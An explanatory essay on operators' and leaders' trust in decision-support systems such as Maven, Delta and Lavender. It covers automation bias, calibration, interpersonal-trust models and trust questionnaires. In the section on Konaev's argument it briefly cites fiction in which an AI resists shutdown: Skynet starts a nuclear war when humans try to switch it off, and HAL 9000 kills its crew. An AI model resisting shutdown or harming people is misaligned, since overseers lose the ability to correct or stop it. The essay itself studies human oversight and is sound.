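# Trust and distrust of autonomous decision-support systems among operators and leaders

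## Decision-support systems and the people who rely on them

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends a judgement or an action, which a person may then accept or reject. Armed forces use such systems to find targets and plan operations, hospitals to check prescriptions, and airlines to advise pilots. The systems are autonomous in that they work out a recommendation without step-by-step human instruction, but they do not act on it. A person decides what to do next, and that decision depends on whether the person trusts the software, distrusts it or has no time to consider the matter. Following bad advice or rejecting good advice can kill people. Researchers have therefore spent decades studying what leads people to rely on machines and when they should.

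### From sensor data to a decision

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support systems back to the 1970s, when they ran on intricate decision trees that engineers wrote by hand. Developers now mostly train the software on large amounts of data instead. Wood and colleagues explain the software's role using the "OODA loop", a US colonel's description of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The software helps with observing and orienting by turning raw intelligence into one coherent picture, and with deciding by generating and ranking possible courses of action.

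The Maven Smart System is the US military's main AI platform for targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how its users get from sensor data to a strike. Maven takes in data feeds such as drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals; US Central Command's version drew on 179 of them in 2024. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around anything that looks like a potential target, and analysts review the labels. A user who selects a boxed object can then compare the weapons or aircraft available to strike it, which an algorithm ranks by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Large language models now let analysts ask questions in ordinary English and request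 possible courses of action.

A person gets machine advice at least twice here, once about what the object is and once about which weapon to use against it, and could reasonably trust one answer more than the other.

The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, according to Pentagon officials cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The officials also said the system helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran. NATO's own version reached full operational capability in June 2026, according to the defence publisher Janes. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. These figures don't measure how often Maven's recommendations were right, which is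 what anyone deciding whether to rely on them would most want to know. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour or judgement, but its productivity figures cover speed and staffing.

Ukraine's Delta system is closer to a shared live map. *Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026) describes an operator with thirty live video feeds on one screen. Andreasen saw parts of the system in use while assigned to the Security Assistance Group–Ukraine. Avengers, an image-recognition program, raises an alert when footage from another crew seems to show a vehicle. Somebody checks the alert, identifies the object and adds it to the map with its position, the time, a picture and the username of whoever reported it. A different unit can then attack, because the local commander has already delegated the authority. *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA* (Mukhina, 2026) reports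 that Germany will adapt the system for its own forces, without access to Ukraine's combat data.

Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems produce lists of targets. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as essentially a database of people. It combines phone and messaging patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Gospel does comparable work for buildings, tunnels, bridges and power installations. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must approve every strike, though accounts conflict on how long officers spent on each approval.

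Outside the military, decision support is most prominent in medicine. A familiar form is the prescribing alert. When a doctor orders a drug, the software compares it with the patient's other medicines, allergies and test results, and warns the doctor if the combination looks dangerous. The doctor may change the order or dismiss the warning. As in the military cases, the machine makes a judgement from data and a person can reject it.

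### Where advice ends and autonomous weapons begin

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when sensor readings match a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user does not know in advance exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where. The weapon need not use AI, and even a landmine meets the definition. The ICRC excludes computer tools that aid human decisions.

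The line between supporting a decision and making one is clearer in law than in practice. *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* (Rozouvan, 2026) describes software from the company behind Maven that can automate the process until a human approves a target, then make the remaining connections from sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier gave the approval on a phone or tablet. Whether that soldier is making a decision depends on what the soldier knows and checks before approving. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* warns of a "human rubber stamp", someone who launches an attack solely on the system's output instead of weighing all the information reasonably available.

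Wood and colleagues argue that target recommendations let people offload the morally weighty part of a choice while still formally making it, and that autonomous weapons raise this problem less. The user of an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand whether the machine will behave acceptably, whereas the user of a decision-support system faces that question with each recommendation, hundreds of times a day if the system is busy.

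### Operators and leaders

Operators and leaders both rely on decision-support systems. An operator works with the system directly and sees its output first. A leader, who may be a commander or a politician, is responsible for the decision and often never uses the software.

Operators and leaders have different evidence for judging a system. An operator at a Delta screen sees the video behind each alert and becomes familiar with the false alarms. A commander who delegates authority to attack also relies on the system, but does so before a target vehicle appears, perhaps based on a briefing. A leader may also depend on several linked systems, and the ICRC points out that an error in one can cascade through the whole process. According to the ICRC, the law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack, whether operators or leaders, to determine whether it is lawful, and they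 remain accountable for that determination whatever the software recommends.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

People often use "trust" and "reliance" interchangeably, which causes much confusion. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, a study of AI in military operations, notes that scholars have treated trust as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. Mayer quotes two standard definitions. The first, from 1995, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, expecting that party to do something that matters to the person trusting. The second defines it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. Both require that something be at stake. Here, trust means willingness to depend on a system or person when a mistake would have serious consequences.

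Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one feels about the system. An analyst who distrusts a program may still follow it because a missile will arrive in forty seconds and there is no other source of information, while a doctor who trusts one may ignore it because hospital rules require a second opinion. Researchers therefore can't reliably predict what people will do from questionnaires about trust, or infer trust from records of what people did.

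Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is in a given situation. An image-recognition model can be excellent over open desert and poor over forest, so no single level of reliance suits both. War makes calibration harder because opponents deliberately change their behaviour. The ICRC observes that training data can quickly lose their value once a conflict begins, so an operator's reliance may be well calibrated in March and badly off by May, even if the operator hasn't changed.

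### Relying too much and too little

The usual terms for failures in the use of automation come from Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which drew mainly on aviation and industry. "Use" is voluntarily switching automation on or off. "Misuse" is over-reliance, when people stop monitoring the machine or let its output replace their own judgement. "Disuse" is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because an alarm has gone off falsely too many times. "Abuse", the only one of the four in which the fault lies with someone other than the operator, is when designers or managers automate a task without regard to the effect on the people left working with it.

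Automation bias is a form of misuse in which a person relies on a machine's advice, or its silence, when the available evidence should have led them to act differently. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows incorrect directions. They use driver-assistance software to illustrate omission. In the first fatal US crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. The British Post Office scandal, in which managers believed a faulty accounting system despite substantial evidence against it, is an example of commission. It led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters.

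The absence of an alert is also a kind of advice, which is easy to overlook. In *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported that the Avengers system detected 70% of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams, a figure that UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine's Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) dates to 2025. That is very useful across tens of thousands of streams, and the ministry reported about 12,000 automatic detections a week in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. But at that rate, an operator who looked only where the system raised an alert would miss three in ten vehicles.

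Mayer describes an aviation study in which pilots who had a computer recommending de-icing procedures did better than pilots without one when the advice was correct, but worse when it was wrong. The computer had replaced some of the judgement that the unaided pilots were still using.

Algorithm aversion is the failure to accept a machine's advice when it is at least as good as the alternative. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. On their reading, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

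A wrong outcome does not by itself prove automation bias or aversion. An operator who accepts a false recommendation that all the available evidence supported was unlucky, not biased. Diagnosing either failure requires knowing what the person could have known at the time, which is often the hardest thing to reconstruct after a real incident.

### A worked example: 100 cases

The advice to "stay alert and question the machine" is incomplete, as a hypothetical example shows. In 100 cases, a system and an operator must judge whether a vehicle on video is military. The system is right in 90 cases, and the operator working alone would be right in 80.

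Now the operator works with the system and overrides 20 of its recommendations, of which 6 were wrong and 14 were right. Because there are only two possible answers, the 6 overrides correct mistakes and the other 14 introduce them. The final score is 90 + 6 − 14 = 82.

This operator caught six of the system's ten errors and could point to those catches as successes. The operator did better than they would have working alone, but got eight more cases wrong than if they had accepted every recommendation without checking.

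If the operator instead catches the same six errors but rejects only two correct recommendations, the score becomes 90 + 6 − 2 = 94, higher than either the system or the operator could achieve alone.

| What the operator does | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works without the system | – | – | 80 |
| Accepts every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 90 |
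| Overrides 20 | 6 | 14 | 82 |
| Overrides 8 | 6 | 2 | 94 |

In yes-or-no decisions, overriding a system raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden recommendations were wrong. This is harder to achieve when the system is more accurate. If a system is right 90 times in 100, and the operator rejects a share *c* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its correct ones, overriding raises accuracy only when 10 × *c* is greater than 90 × *f*, so *c* must be more than nine times *f*. For a system that is right 99 times in 100, *c* must be more than 99 times *f*.

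Overriding that used to do harm can become useful if the system gets worse, perhaps because the enemy has started using decoys, even if the operator's habits stay the same. The operator who scored 82 catches 60% of errors and rejects about 16% of correct answers. If the system is now right in only 60 cases, those habits produce about 75 correct answers, 15 more than accepting everything.

Mistakes in war and medicine are seldom equally bad, but the comparison so far counts them equally. Suppose each of the 20 overrides rejected a recommendation to strike, so that the operator avoided six wrongful strikes and missed 14 military targets. If hitting a civilian vehicle is three times as bad as letting a military one go, the avoided strikes weigh 18 against 14 for the missed targets. The operator then did better than the system, despite having 82 correct answers to the system's 90.

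## How far trust in a machine resembles trust in a person

The calculation in the 100-case example requires error rates, but few operators know a system's error rate for the terrain and enemy they face. They judge the system from patchy evidence, much as they would judge a new colleague. Researchers studying automation noticed this similarity and borrowed theories of trust from work on couples and workplaces. Those theories apply well to machines on competence but poorly on motives and goodwill, and goodwill is a large part of what makes trust between people last.

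### Trust between couples and colleagues

In *Trust in close relationships*, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) surveyed established couples and divided trust into three components. Predictability is the expectation that a partner will keep behaving as before. Dependability is the belief that the partner's character justifies confidence when there is a risk of being hurt. Faith is confidence that the partner will keep caring in situations the couple has not yet met. Rempel and colleagues proposed that the components develop in that order, as people move from watching what a partner does to forming a view of why.

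Four decades later, in *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, Rempel calls the survey "seriously under-powered", meaning it had too few participants for firm results, but later studies support the emphasis on motives. When Rempel and a student followed couples for two years, changes in trust depended less on how a partner had behaved in a conflict than on whether the other partner attributed the behaviour to good motives. In a laboratory study of 82 couples, the researchers asked some participants to recall a time when their partner had let them down, then had each couple discuss a difficult issue. High-trust couples reacted more positively after recalling a disappointment than high-trust couples in the other conditions. They seem to have fitted the bad memory into a generally good opinion of their partner.

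Workplace research produced a similar division. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and named three qualities that make someone worth trusting. (This is a different Mayer from the one who studied military AI.) Ability is skill at the task, integrity is keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts, and benevolence is wishing that person well. A surgeon who is skilled and truthful about the risks of an operation, but recommends it mainly because it pays, has ability and some integrity but little benevolence, and a patient who found out would probably want a second opinion.

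### The same ideas applied to automation

In 1987 Bonnie Muir proposed that trust in a machine grows through the same stages as trust in a spouse. Operators would first learn to predict the machine, then come to see it as dependable, and finally have faith in it in unfamiliar conditions. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people and machines, kept the three-way division but did not treat the parts as stages. It sorted fourteen earlier accounts of trust under three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does and how reliably. Process is how it works and whether that method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it for that.

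| Question about the other party | Couples (1985) | Workplaces (1995) | Automation (2004) | Example: software that spots vehicles on video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it do, and how well? | Predictability | Ability | Performance | It found most of the vehicles in last month's footage |
| How does it go about it? | Dependability | Integrity | Process | It matches shapes, so camouflage nets may defeat it |
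| Why does it do it? | Faith | Benevolence | Purpose | Its designers built it to find vehicles, not to tell soldiers from civilians |

Some experimental evidence supports keeping the rows apart. In a simulated pasteurisation plant, participants rated their trust in the controls on a separate scale for each kind of information. Changes in how well the plant was running most affected the performance ratings, while the presence of a fault most affected the process ratings.

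The matches within each row are looser than the table suggests. Predictability differs from ability, since a machine can be predictably wrong. Lee and See cite experiments in which a small fault with erratic effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. This reaction is sensible, because operators can correct for a gauge that always reads ten degrees high. The bottom row fits worst. Benevolence means goodwill towards the person who trusts, and a targeting system can serve its designers' purpose exactly without having any goodwill towards its operator.

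Muir's later work with Neville Moray did not fit the stages Muir had proposed. Their operators began with faith, moved on to dependability and reached predictability last, because they had read a description of what the automation was for before they saw it run. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available, in whatever order it arrives. They see the same pattern in temporary teams of strangers, who have to trust one another before anyone has a track record. A soldier posted to a unit that uses a new system is in a similar position, with a briefing on the system's purpose but no experience of its mistakes.

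The three kinds of information also affect how easily trust breaks. According to the research that Lee and See review, trust is fairly stable when it rests on several bases and volatile when it rests on one, and an understanding of motives protects it better than a good record alone. If so, trust in machines should usually be more brittle than trust in people. Someone who forgets an appointment may still be a good friend, but when a user has only a machine's record to go on, a mistake weakens the only basis for trusting it.

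### The objection that a machine can only be relied on

Some philosophers think that the borrowing was a mistake from the start. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trusting people differs from merely counting on them, because only trust can be betrayed. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. Had he slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Applied to decision-support systems, the argument goes like this:

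1. To trust a party is to be open to betrayal by it, and not just to disappointment.
2. Only a party with intentions or obligations can betray anyone.
3. A decision-support system has neither. It can give a wrong answer or break down.
4. Therefore nobody can trust a decision-support system, only rely on it.

In *Trust in AI*, a study of military command published by the Royal United Services Institute in London, Balis and O'Neill (2022) write that there can be no trust without the possibility of betrayal. They then settle on a definition that requires only positive expectations of a system's behaviour, whatever its motives. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they use "betrayal" as a strong word for risk.

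One reply is to reject the first premise. Rempel now treats the core of trust as certainty that the future will turn out as expected. On that view almost anything can be trusted, and Rempel's list includes self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. A confident expectation of harm would also qualify, so Rempel calls that distrust. Baier's followers can fairly answer that Rempel is describing something other than trust. But keeping the word "trust" for machines is practical, because if "reliance" means behaviour, the attitude needs a different word.

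Another reply accepts all the premises but holds that the people who design or supply a machine can betray its users. Lee and See say that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers, and Balis and O'Neill count the provider of a system as part of what its users trust. Suppose a contractor knows that its software mistakes ambulances for army trucks in snow, and hides this from the army that buys it. If a crew then attacks an ambulance on the software's advice, the contractor has betrayed the crew, even though the software has only malfunctioned.

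Trust in both people and machines can rest on institutions. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the training and regulation behind the job, and an officer who has never seen the results of a system's tests may trust the office that ran them. Balis and O'Neill consider organisational trust the hardest kind to achieve and perhaps the most important.

Honest and careful engineers can build a system that works badly in forests, so trusting them gives an operator little evidence that the next recommendation is right. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, whom Balis and O'Neill cite as a critic, concludes that nobody needs to trust an AI at all, because people can engineer it for accountability and hold other people responsible when it fails. Bryson's position and the reply about makers differ over the word "trust", but both hold people responsible for failures. Under either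 view, the user still needs to find out whether the system is likely to be right, which tests in relevant conditions can show, and whether the supplier has been honest about those tests, which is a matter for inspectors and contracts.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, draws on work by the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman on the words people use for trust, which fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. The first two make up "performance trust" and the last two "moral trust". Baier's objection has most force against moral trust, but Wood thinks some moral trust in machines can make sense. One targeting program may hit vehicles very reliably but ignore nearby civilians, while another strikes less often because its designers made it hold back. A peacekeeping force could reasonably trust only the second, without supposing that it has a conscience. This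 kind of restraint is a design feature that people can test. Wood doubts, however, that an AI could be sincere at all.

### Experiments with human and machine partners

In practice, people may treat machine and human partners alike. *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust* (Madhavan and Wiegmann, 2007) reviews research comparing the two. Lee and See describe one such comparison, an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller. Others believed they were handing it to another operator, but the same controller did the work, so any difference in behaviour came from what the participants believed.

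Trust developed in much the same way in both groups, and it dropped quickly in both when the partner's performance declined. Participants' decisions to hand over control followed their trust fairly closely when the partner was automation, but trust mattered less with the supposed human, where participants also considered how they themselves looked to others. Those who thought they seemed untrustworthy were more willing to let the other "operator" take over. The experimenters suggest that people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but keep all of it when the partner is a machine.

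Unlike trust in a machine, trust between people is mutual, and each person acts partly with the other's opinion in mind. A colleague who knows you depend on them may check their work more carefully, but a program's output does not improve because someone relies on it, unless its designers have arranged for that.

Other results in the same review show people holding machines to a different standard. In work by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet they were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. People who initially expected perfection gave up on an aid once they saw it make mistakes. In another study, participants had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system that was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well, so a difference in quality can't explain the difference in confidence.

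These experiments are more than twenty years old, and most involved systems that ran a pump or flagged a target. Lee and See expected people to be more likely to attribute motives to machines once machines could speak. Maven's users can now ask it questions in ordinary English, so results from pump controllers that couldn't speak may understate how socially people respond to it. The experiments also don't show whether responding socially helps people judge when a system is right.

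### Sherman at Vicksburg

Trust in a person can lead someone to carry out a plan they think is wrong. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) gives an example from the American Civil War. In 1863, after months of failing to capture Vicksburg, a Confederate stronghold on the Mississippi, General Ulysses S. Grant decided to leave his supply lines, march between two enemy forces and attack the city from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman thought this reckless, and said that Grant was walking into a position an enemy would gladly spend a year trying to get him into. Sherman carried out his part anyway, and Vicksburg fell. Hill and Blair explain that Sherman knew and trusted Grant, and they expect AI to propose strategies that commanders will find just as baffling.

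They also write that Sherman followed orders, which is a different explanation from trust. A general who refuses an order can lose his command, so obedience alone would account for what Sherman did. By obeying, he relied on Grant whether or not he trusted him. To attribute his actions to trust, a historian would need some sign that Sherman would have been slower to obey a commander he thought less of. The roles are also reversed compared with decision support, since Sherman was taking Grant's orders, not weighing his advice.

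If trust was part of the reason Sherman followed a plan he objected to, it had several grounds. Sherman had seen Grant command in earlier battles. He could object to Grant in person, and when Grant went ahead, he knew Grant had heard the objection. Grant would also be marching with the army and would share in any disaster. A decision-support system can reliably offer only the first of these, a record of past performance. It faces no danger, and a commander who spots a problem with its plan may be unable to find out whether its calculations covered that problem.

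Even a track record is weaker evidence than it looks. Grant's plan went against the military orthodoxy of the time, so Sherman had to judge it by what he knew of Grant, trusting that someone who had shown good judgement in one campaign would show it in the next. The same inference is riskier with software, which can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one for reasons unrelated to judgement.

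The example also benefits from hindsight. On 3 July 1863, the day before Vicksburg surrendered, the Confederate general James Longstreet sent infantry across open ground at Gettysburg on Robert E. Lee's orders. Longstreet, who knew Lee at least as well as Sherman knew Grant, had told him that the attack would fail. The attackers lost about half their men. Knowing the commander may help explain why both generals acted against their own judgement, but it can't show that either was right to do so.

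### Dogs and their handlers

Wood looks outside human relationships for a better comparison and proposes the dogs that armies train for combat. A handler cannot see a dog's reasoning and knows that it may disobey, yet still trusts it with dangerous work. Other writers have likened military AI to child soldiers, which Wood rejects as too unpredictable and too morally loaded, or to centaurs, half human and half horse, which hides the fact that a machine can act independently. On Wood's view, people who work with opaque AI in war or medicine should think of themselves as handlers instead of users.

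Wood argues that trust depends more on familiarity than on transparency. Human minds are opaque too, yet people trust one another. Pilots and tank commanders often sense that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. To give AI operators the same feel for their systems, Wood proposes that they take part in the system's training, see the data, try to trick it into mistakes, and stay involved when technicians repair it. An officer may order a mission, but the system's handler decides whether deploying it is lawful and safe, and is responsible for what it does.

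That is a more useful picture than Sherman and Grant, because operators can learn from it what sort of experience to collect. But familiarity can raise trust without improving predictions. Wood concedes in a footnote that pet owners, who trust their animals more than an animal psychologist might, are not always as good at predicting what the animals will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. An operator who has a strong feel for a system but is poor at foreseeing its errors would be confident but badly calibrated.

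Dogs and software also go wrong differently. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, and its mistake is specific to that occasion. Software errs because of corrupted data, jamming or a flaw in the program, often with no outward sign. Wood notes that one such mistake may point to a larger failing, which a network can spread across many machines at once. Operators may be slow to recognize this. In the experiments that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers nearby. This was reasonable because the controllers worked independently, but it would be unwise to reason the same way about a hundred screens running the same model.

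The handler model is also harder to apply to a system that has many users or changes quickly. A dog has one handler or a few, and it behaves much the same from week to week. Maven has far too many users for all of them to have helped train it, and a software update can change how a system behaves overnight. The model therefore suits a small crew with its own machine better than a headquarters using a shared service. It also seems unfair to hold handlers responsible for a system's mistakes if somebody else trained it and the handlers have only a few seconds to check each recommendation.

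Handlers also grow fond of their dogs, but Wood would rather soldiers did not become attached to expendable equipment. Some have already become attached to quite simple robots. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot, and another, in tears, asked a repair shop to rebuild one called "Scooby-Doo". Wood suggests pairing soldiers with the software and loading it into a vehicle just before use, so that they keep the same software if the vehicle is lost.

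Wood wants handlers to regard an AI as a collaborator, whether or not it really is an agent, because people who see it as a tool may forget that it can surprise them. But handlers who think of it as a collaborator may expect loyalty or common sense from it, the qualities it is least likely to have.

### Konaev's argument about unequal power

In *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, a chapter on what science fiction can teach armed forces about trust, Konaev offers another argument against using human teams as a model for trust in machines. She writes that trust between people and machines depends on unequal power, which damages trust among people.

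Konaev cites research on inequality and status in human teams. Sports teams with more unequal pay tend to play worse, and struggles over status make team members communicate less openly. Armies that treat every ethnic group as full citizens do better in battle than armies that don't, while regimes that promote relatives and loyalists end up with incompetent forces. Her evidence about machines comes from fiction. Robots and computers in films are often cleverer than the people they serve, but people trust them as long as people set the goals and the machines carry them out. In the *Terminator* films, the United States puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its strategic defences, and Skynet starts a nuclear war after it becomes self-aware and humans try to switch it off. Konaev concludes that giving machines the independence to be good teammates could destroy the control that lets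 people trust them.

Konaev's evidence about people is sounder, but it doesn't fully support her conclusion. Most of it concerns unfair or unearned inequality, and much of it measures performance instead of trust. Armies are steeply unequal by design, yet soldiers can trust officers who have the power to send them to their deaths. *Antecedents of trust in supervisors, subordinates, and peers*, a survey of 187 human-resources professionals, found that the 1995 model of ability, benevolence and integrity applied to trust up and down a hierarchy as well as between equals. People can therefore trust across a difference in power, at least when they accept the reasons for it, so the contrast with machines is less stark than Konaev suggests.

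The claim about machines also conflicts with the definition of trust by Mayer and colleagues, which ends with the words "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". By that definition, someone who will use a machine only if they can switch it off is supervising it, perhaps wisely, but does not trust it much. The definition is compatible with a more modest version of Konaev's point, that people depend on a machine more willingly when they can stop it. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same system and letting only one group overrule it.

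Films can't replace that test. A screenwriter invents both what the machine does and how people react, and reliable machines make dull stories, so the number of robot uprisings on screen doesn't show how often trust breaks down in real teams. The stories also disagree with each other. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 kills its crewmates because of faulty programming, which requires no consciousness, while the increasingly sentient programs in *Her* simply leave. Konaev takes both films to show that the trouble starts when people lose control, whether or not the machine is conscious.

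Fiction is evidence of the expectations people bring to machines. Konaev cites a survey in which people who watched more films and television about killer robots were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Watching may have shaped their opinions, or people who already disliked the idea may have enjoyed the films more. Either way, recruits may have firm views about machines before they first use a targeting system.

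Konaev reports mixed findings from research on actual users. People tend to start with high trust in AI that they cannot see, including decision-support software, and operators who find it harder to work out what lay behind a machine's decision come to accept its answers without question. This is a problem for her thesis, since these operators are losing control in practice but still go along with the machine. Heather Roff and David Danks argue, by contrast, that soldiers will struggle to trust weapons that adapt in ways they cannot follow. These findings and that argument may be compatible, because people can accept an answer without trusting its source.

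A decision-support system does not change the formal balance of power, because a person can always refuse its advice, but the actual balance may still shift. Hill and Blair foresee commanders becoming the agents of an AI system, carrying out strategies they cannot understand. Such a commander would keep Grant's authority but be in much the same position as Sherman, except that Sherman had known Grant for years.

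## What distrust is and how it differs from merely not relying

Distrust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so whether someone relies on a machine does not show whether they distrust it. Researchers disagree about whether distrust is the bottom of a single scale that rises to complete trust or a separate attitude that a person can hold alongside trust. The answer affects what a low score on a trust questionnaire means.

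### One dimension or two

Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of interpersonal Trust*, count the 1995 workplace model of ability, benevolence and integrity among the one-dimensional theories, in which any gain in trust is an equal loss of distrust. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998), in *Trust and distrust*, had already proposed an alternative that treated trust as a confident expectation that someone will behave well and distrust as a confident expectation that they will behave badly. They argued that both can exist in the same relationship because it has many aspects. For example, you might trust a colleague to write an honest report but fully expect it to be late.

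*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a chatbot. A newcomer has no grounds for trust or distrust. A user who has seen the chatbot write good poems may trust it so much that they also believe the scientific references it gives. Another user, let down by false references, may stop using it even for poems. Scharowski and colleagues prefer a fourth attitude, combining high trust and high distrust, in which the user relies on the chatbot for poems but checks every reference.

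A defender of the single scale can reply that poems and references are different matters, and that the user has only one attitude to each. It is hard to see how anyone could confidently expect the same program to be both right and wrong about the same picture. Newcomers provide a better argument for two dimensions, because a low score on a single scale could come from bad experience or from no experience. Someone with no experience needs information about the system, whereas someone with bad experience may need a better system.

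Distrust also seems to involve more effort than a lack of trust. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann, whose work Scharowski and colleagues draw on, saw trust and distrust as two ways of coping with uncertainty. People who trust put bad outcomes out of their minds and go ahead, while people who distrust dwell on them and take precautions. Someone who has never heard of a system does neither, so they lack trust in it without distrusting it.

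### The standard questionnaire

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has 12 statements and comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998; journal version 2000). To develop it, the team collected 96 words connected with trust and recruited 120 people to rate them. Some people rated how closely each word was related to trust, and others rated how closely it was related to distrust. The average ratings for trust and distrust had correlations of −0.95 to −0.96, where −1 means perfect opposition. Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites.

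Another 30 people then judged how similar the 30 most relevant words were to one another, and the team turned the resulting clusters into statements. Seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system", and five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive". Researchers usually reverse the scores on those five and average all 12 into a single trust score.

The correlation came from ratings of words, though, not of machines. It shows that English speakers use "trust" and "distrust" as opposites, but a person could still feel both towards the same machine, just as many people both love and hate a brother or sister.

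Later researchers examined how people answer the questionnaire about an actual system. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for estimating how many underlying attitudes could explain a pattern of answers. In 2008 Spain and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 60 students who had done a monitoring task with an automated aid, and found that two related factors fitted the answers better than one. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, found the same two factors in data from six US Army Research Laboratory experiments in which participants looked for targets with the help of an autonomous agent. The 503 completed questionnaires came from only 91 participants.

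Scharowski and colleagues ran a much larger test, in which 1,485 Americans each watched one video of a driverless car and one of a chatbot. One system worked properly and the other failed. The failing car appeared not to slow down for a pedestrian, and the failing chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000. A one-factor model fitted the viewers' answers poorly, and a two-factor model fitted better but still missed one common benchmark. Trust and distrust correlated at −0.70. Scharowski and colleagues contrast this with the near-perfect correlation in the original study, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because theirs describes viewers' answers about a system and the original describes average ratings of words.

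The feelings that went with trust and distrust were not exact opposites either. Viewers who trusted a system more also felt more enthusiastic and alert (a correlation of 0.41), but those feelings were only weakly related to distrust (−0.17).

The split may still come from the wording. All the distrust statements criticise the system and all the trust statements praise it. People sometimes misread or skim critical statements, which alone can make a single attitude look like two. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem, as do McGrath, Lack and colleagues, who also found two factors (*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, 2025). The evidence for two attitudes would be stronger if the distrust score predicted something the trust score did not, such as how often an operator double-checks an answer. Wright and colleagues cite research on human teams in which the two scores predicted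 different outcomes, but neither Scharowski's nor McGrath's team observed anyone using a system.

Until it is settled whether trust and distrust are one attitude or two, researchers lose little by reporting a separate score for each. If they are one attitude, one score will fall as the other rises. If they are two, a single average hides the difference between a user who knows nothing about a system and one who has learned to distrust it.

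### When self-confidence exceeds trust

People may also leave a machine unused because they think they can do the job better themselves. John Lee studied this in four experiments for his 1992 doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, and published the main results with Neville Moray in 1994 under the same title.

Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, pumping liquid through a heater. Liquid that was too cool had to go round again, and liquid that was too hot spoiled. The plant had three automatic controllers, and participants could switch to manual control whenever they liked. As faults occurred, the experimenters recorded how much participants trusted the controllers, how confident they were in their own manual control, and which of the two they used.

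Lee and Moray found that participants generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their self-confidence, and took over when their self-confidence was higher. A statistical model that combined the two ratings with each person's general leaning for or against automation accounted for between 61% and 87% of the variation in use of the three controllers. A fault affected trust over several trials.

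When operators weigh their trust in a controller against their confidence in their own skill, the one who trusts it more can be the one who takes over. Suppose one operator rates the controller 7 out of 10 and their own skill 8, while another rates the controller 4 and their own skill 3. The first operator takes over and the second leaves the automation on.

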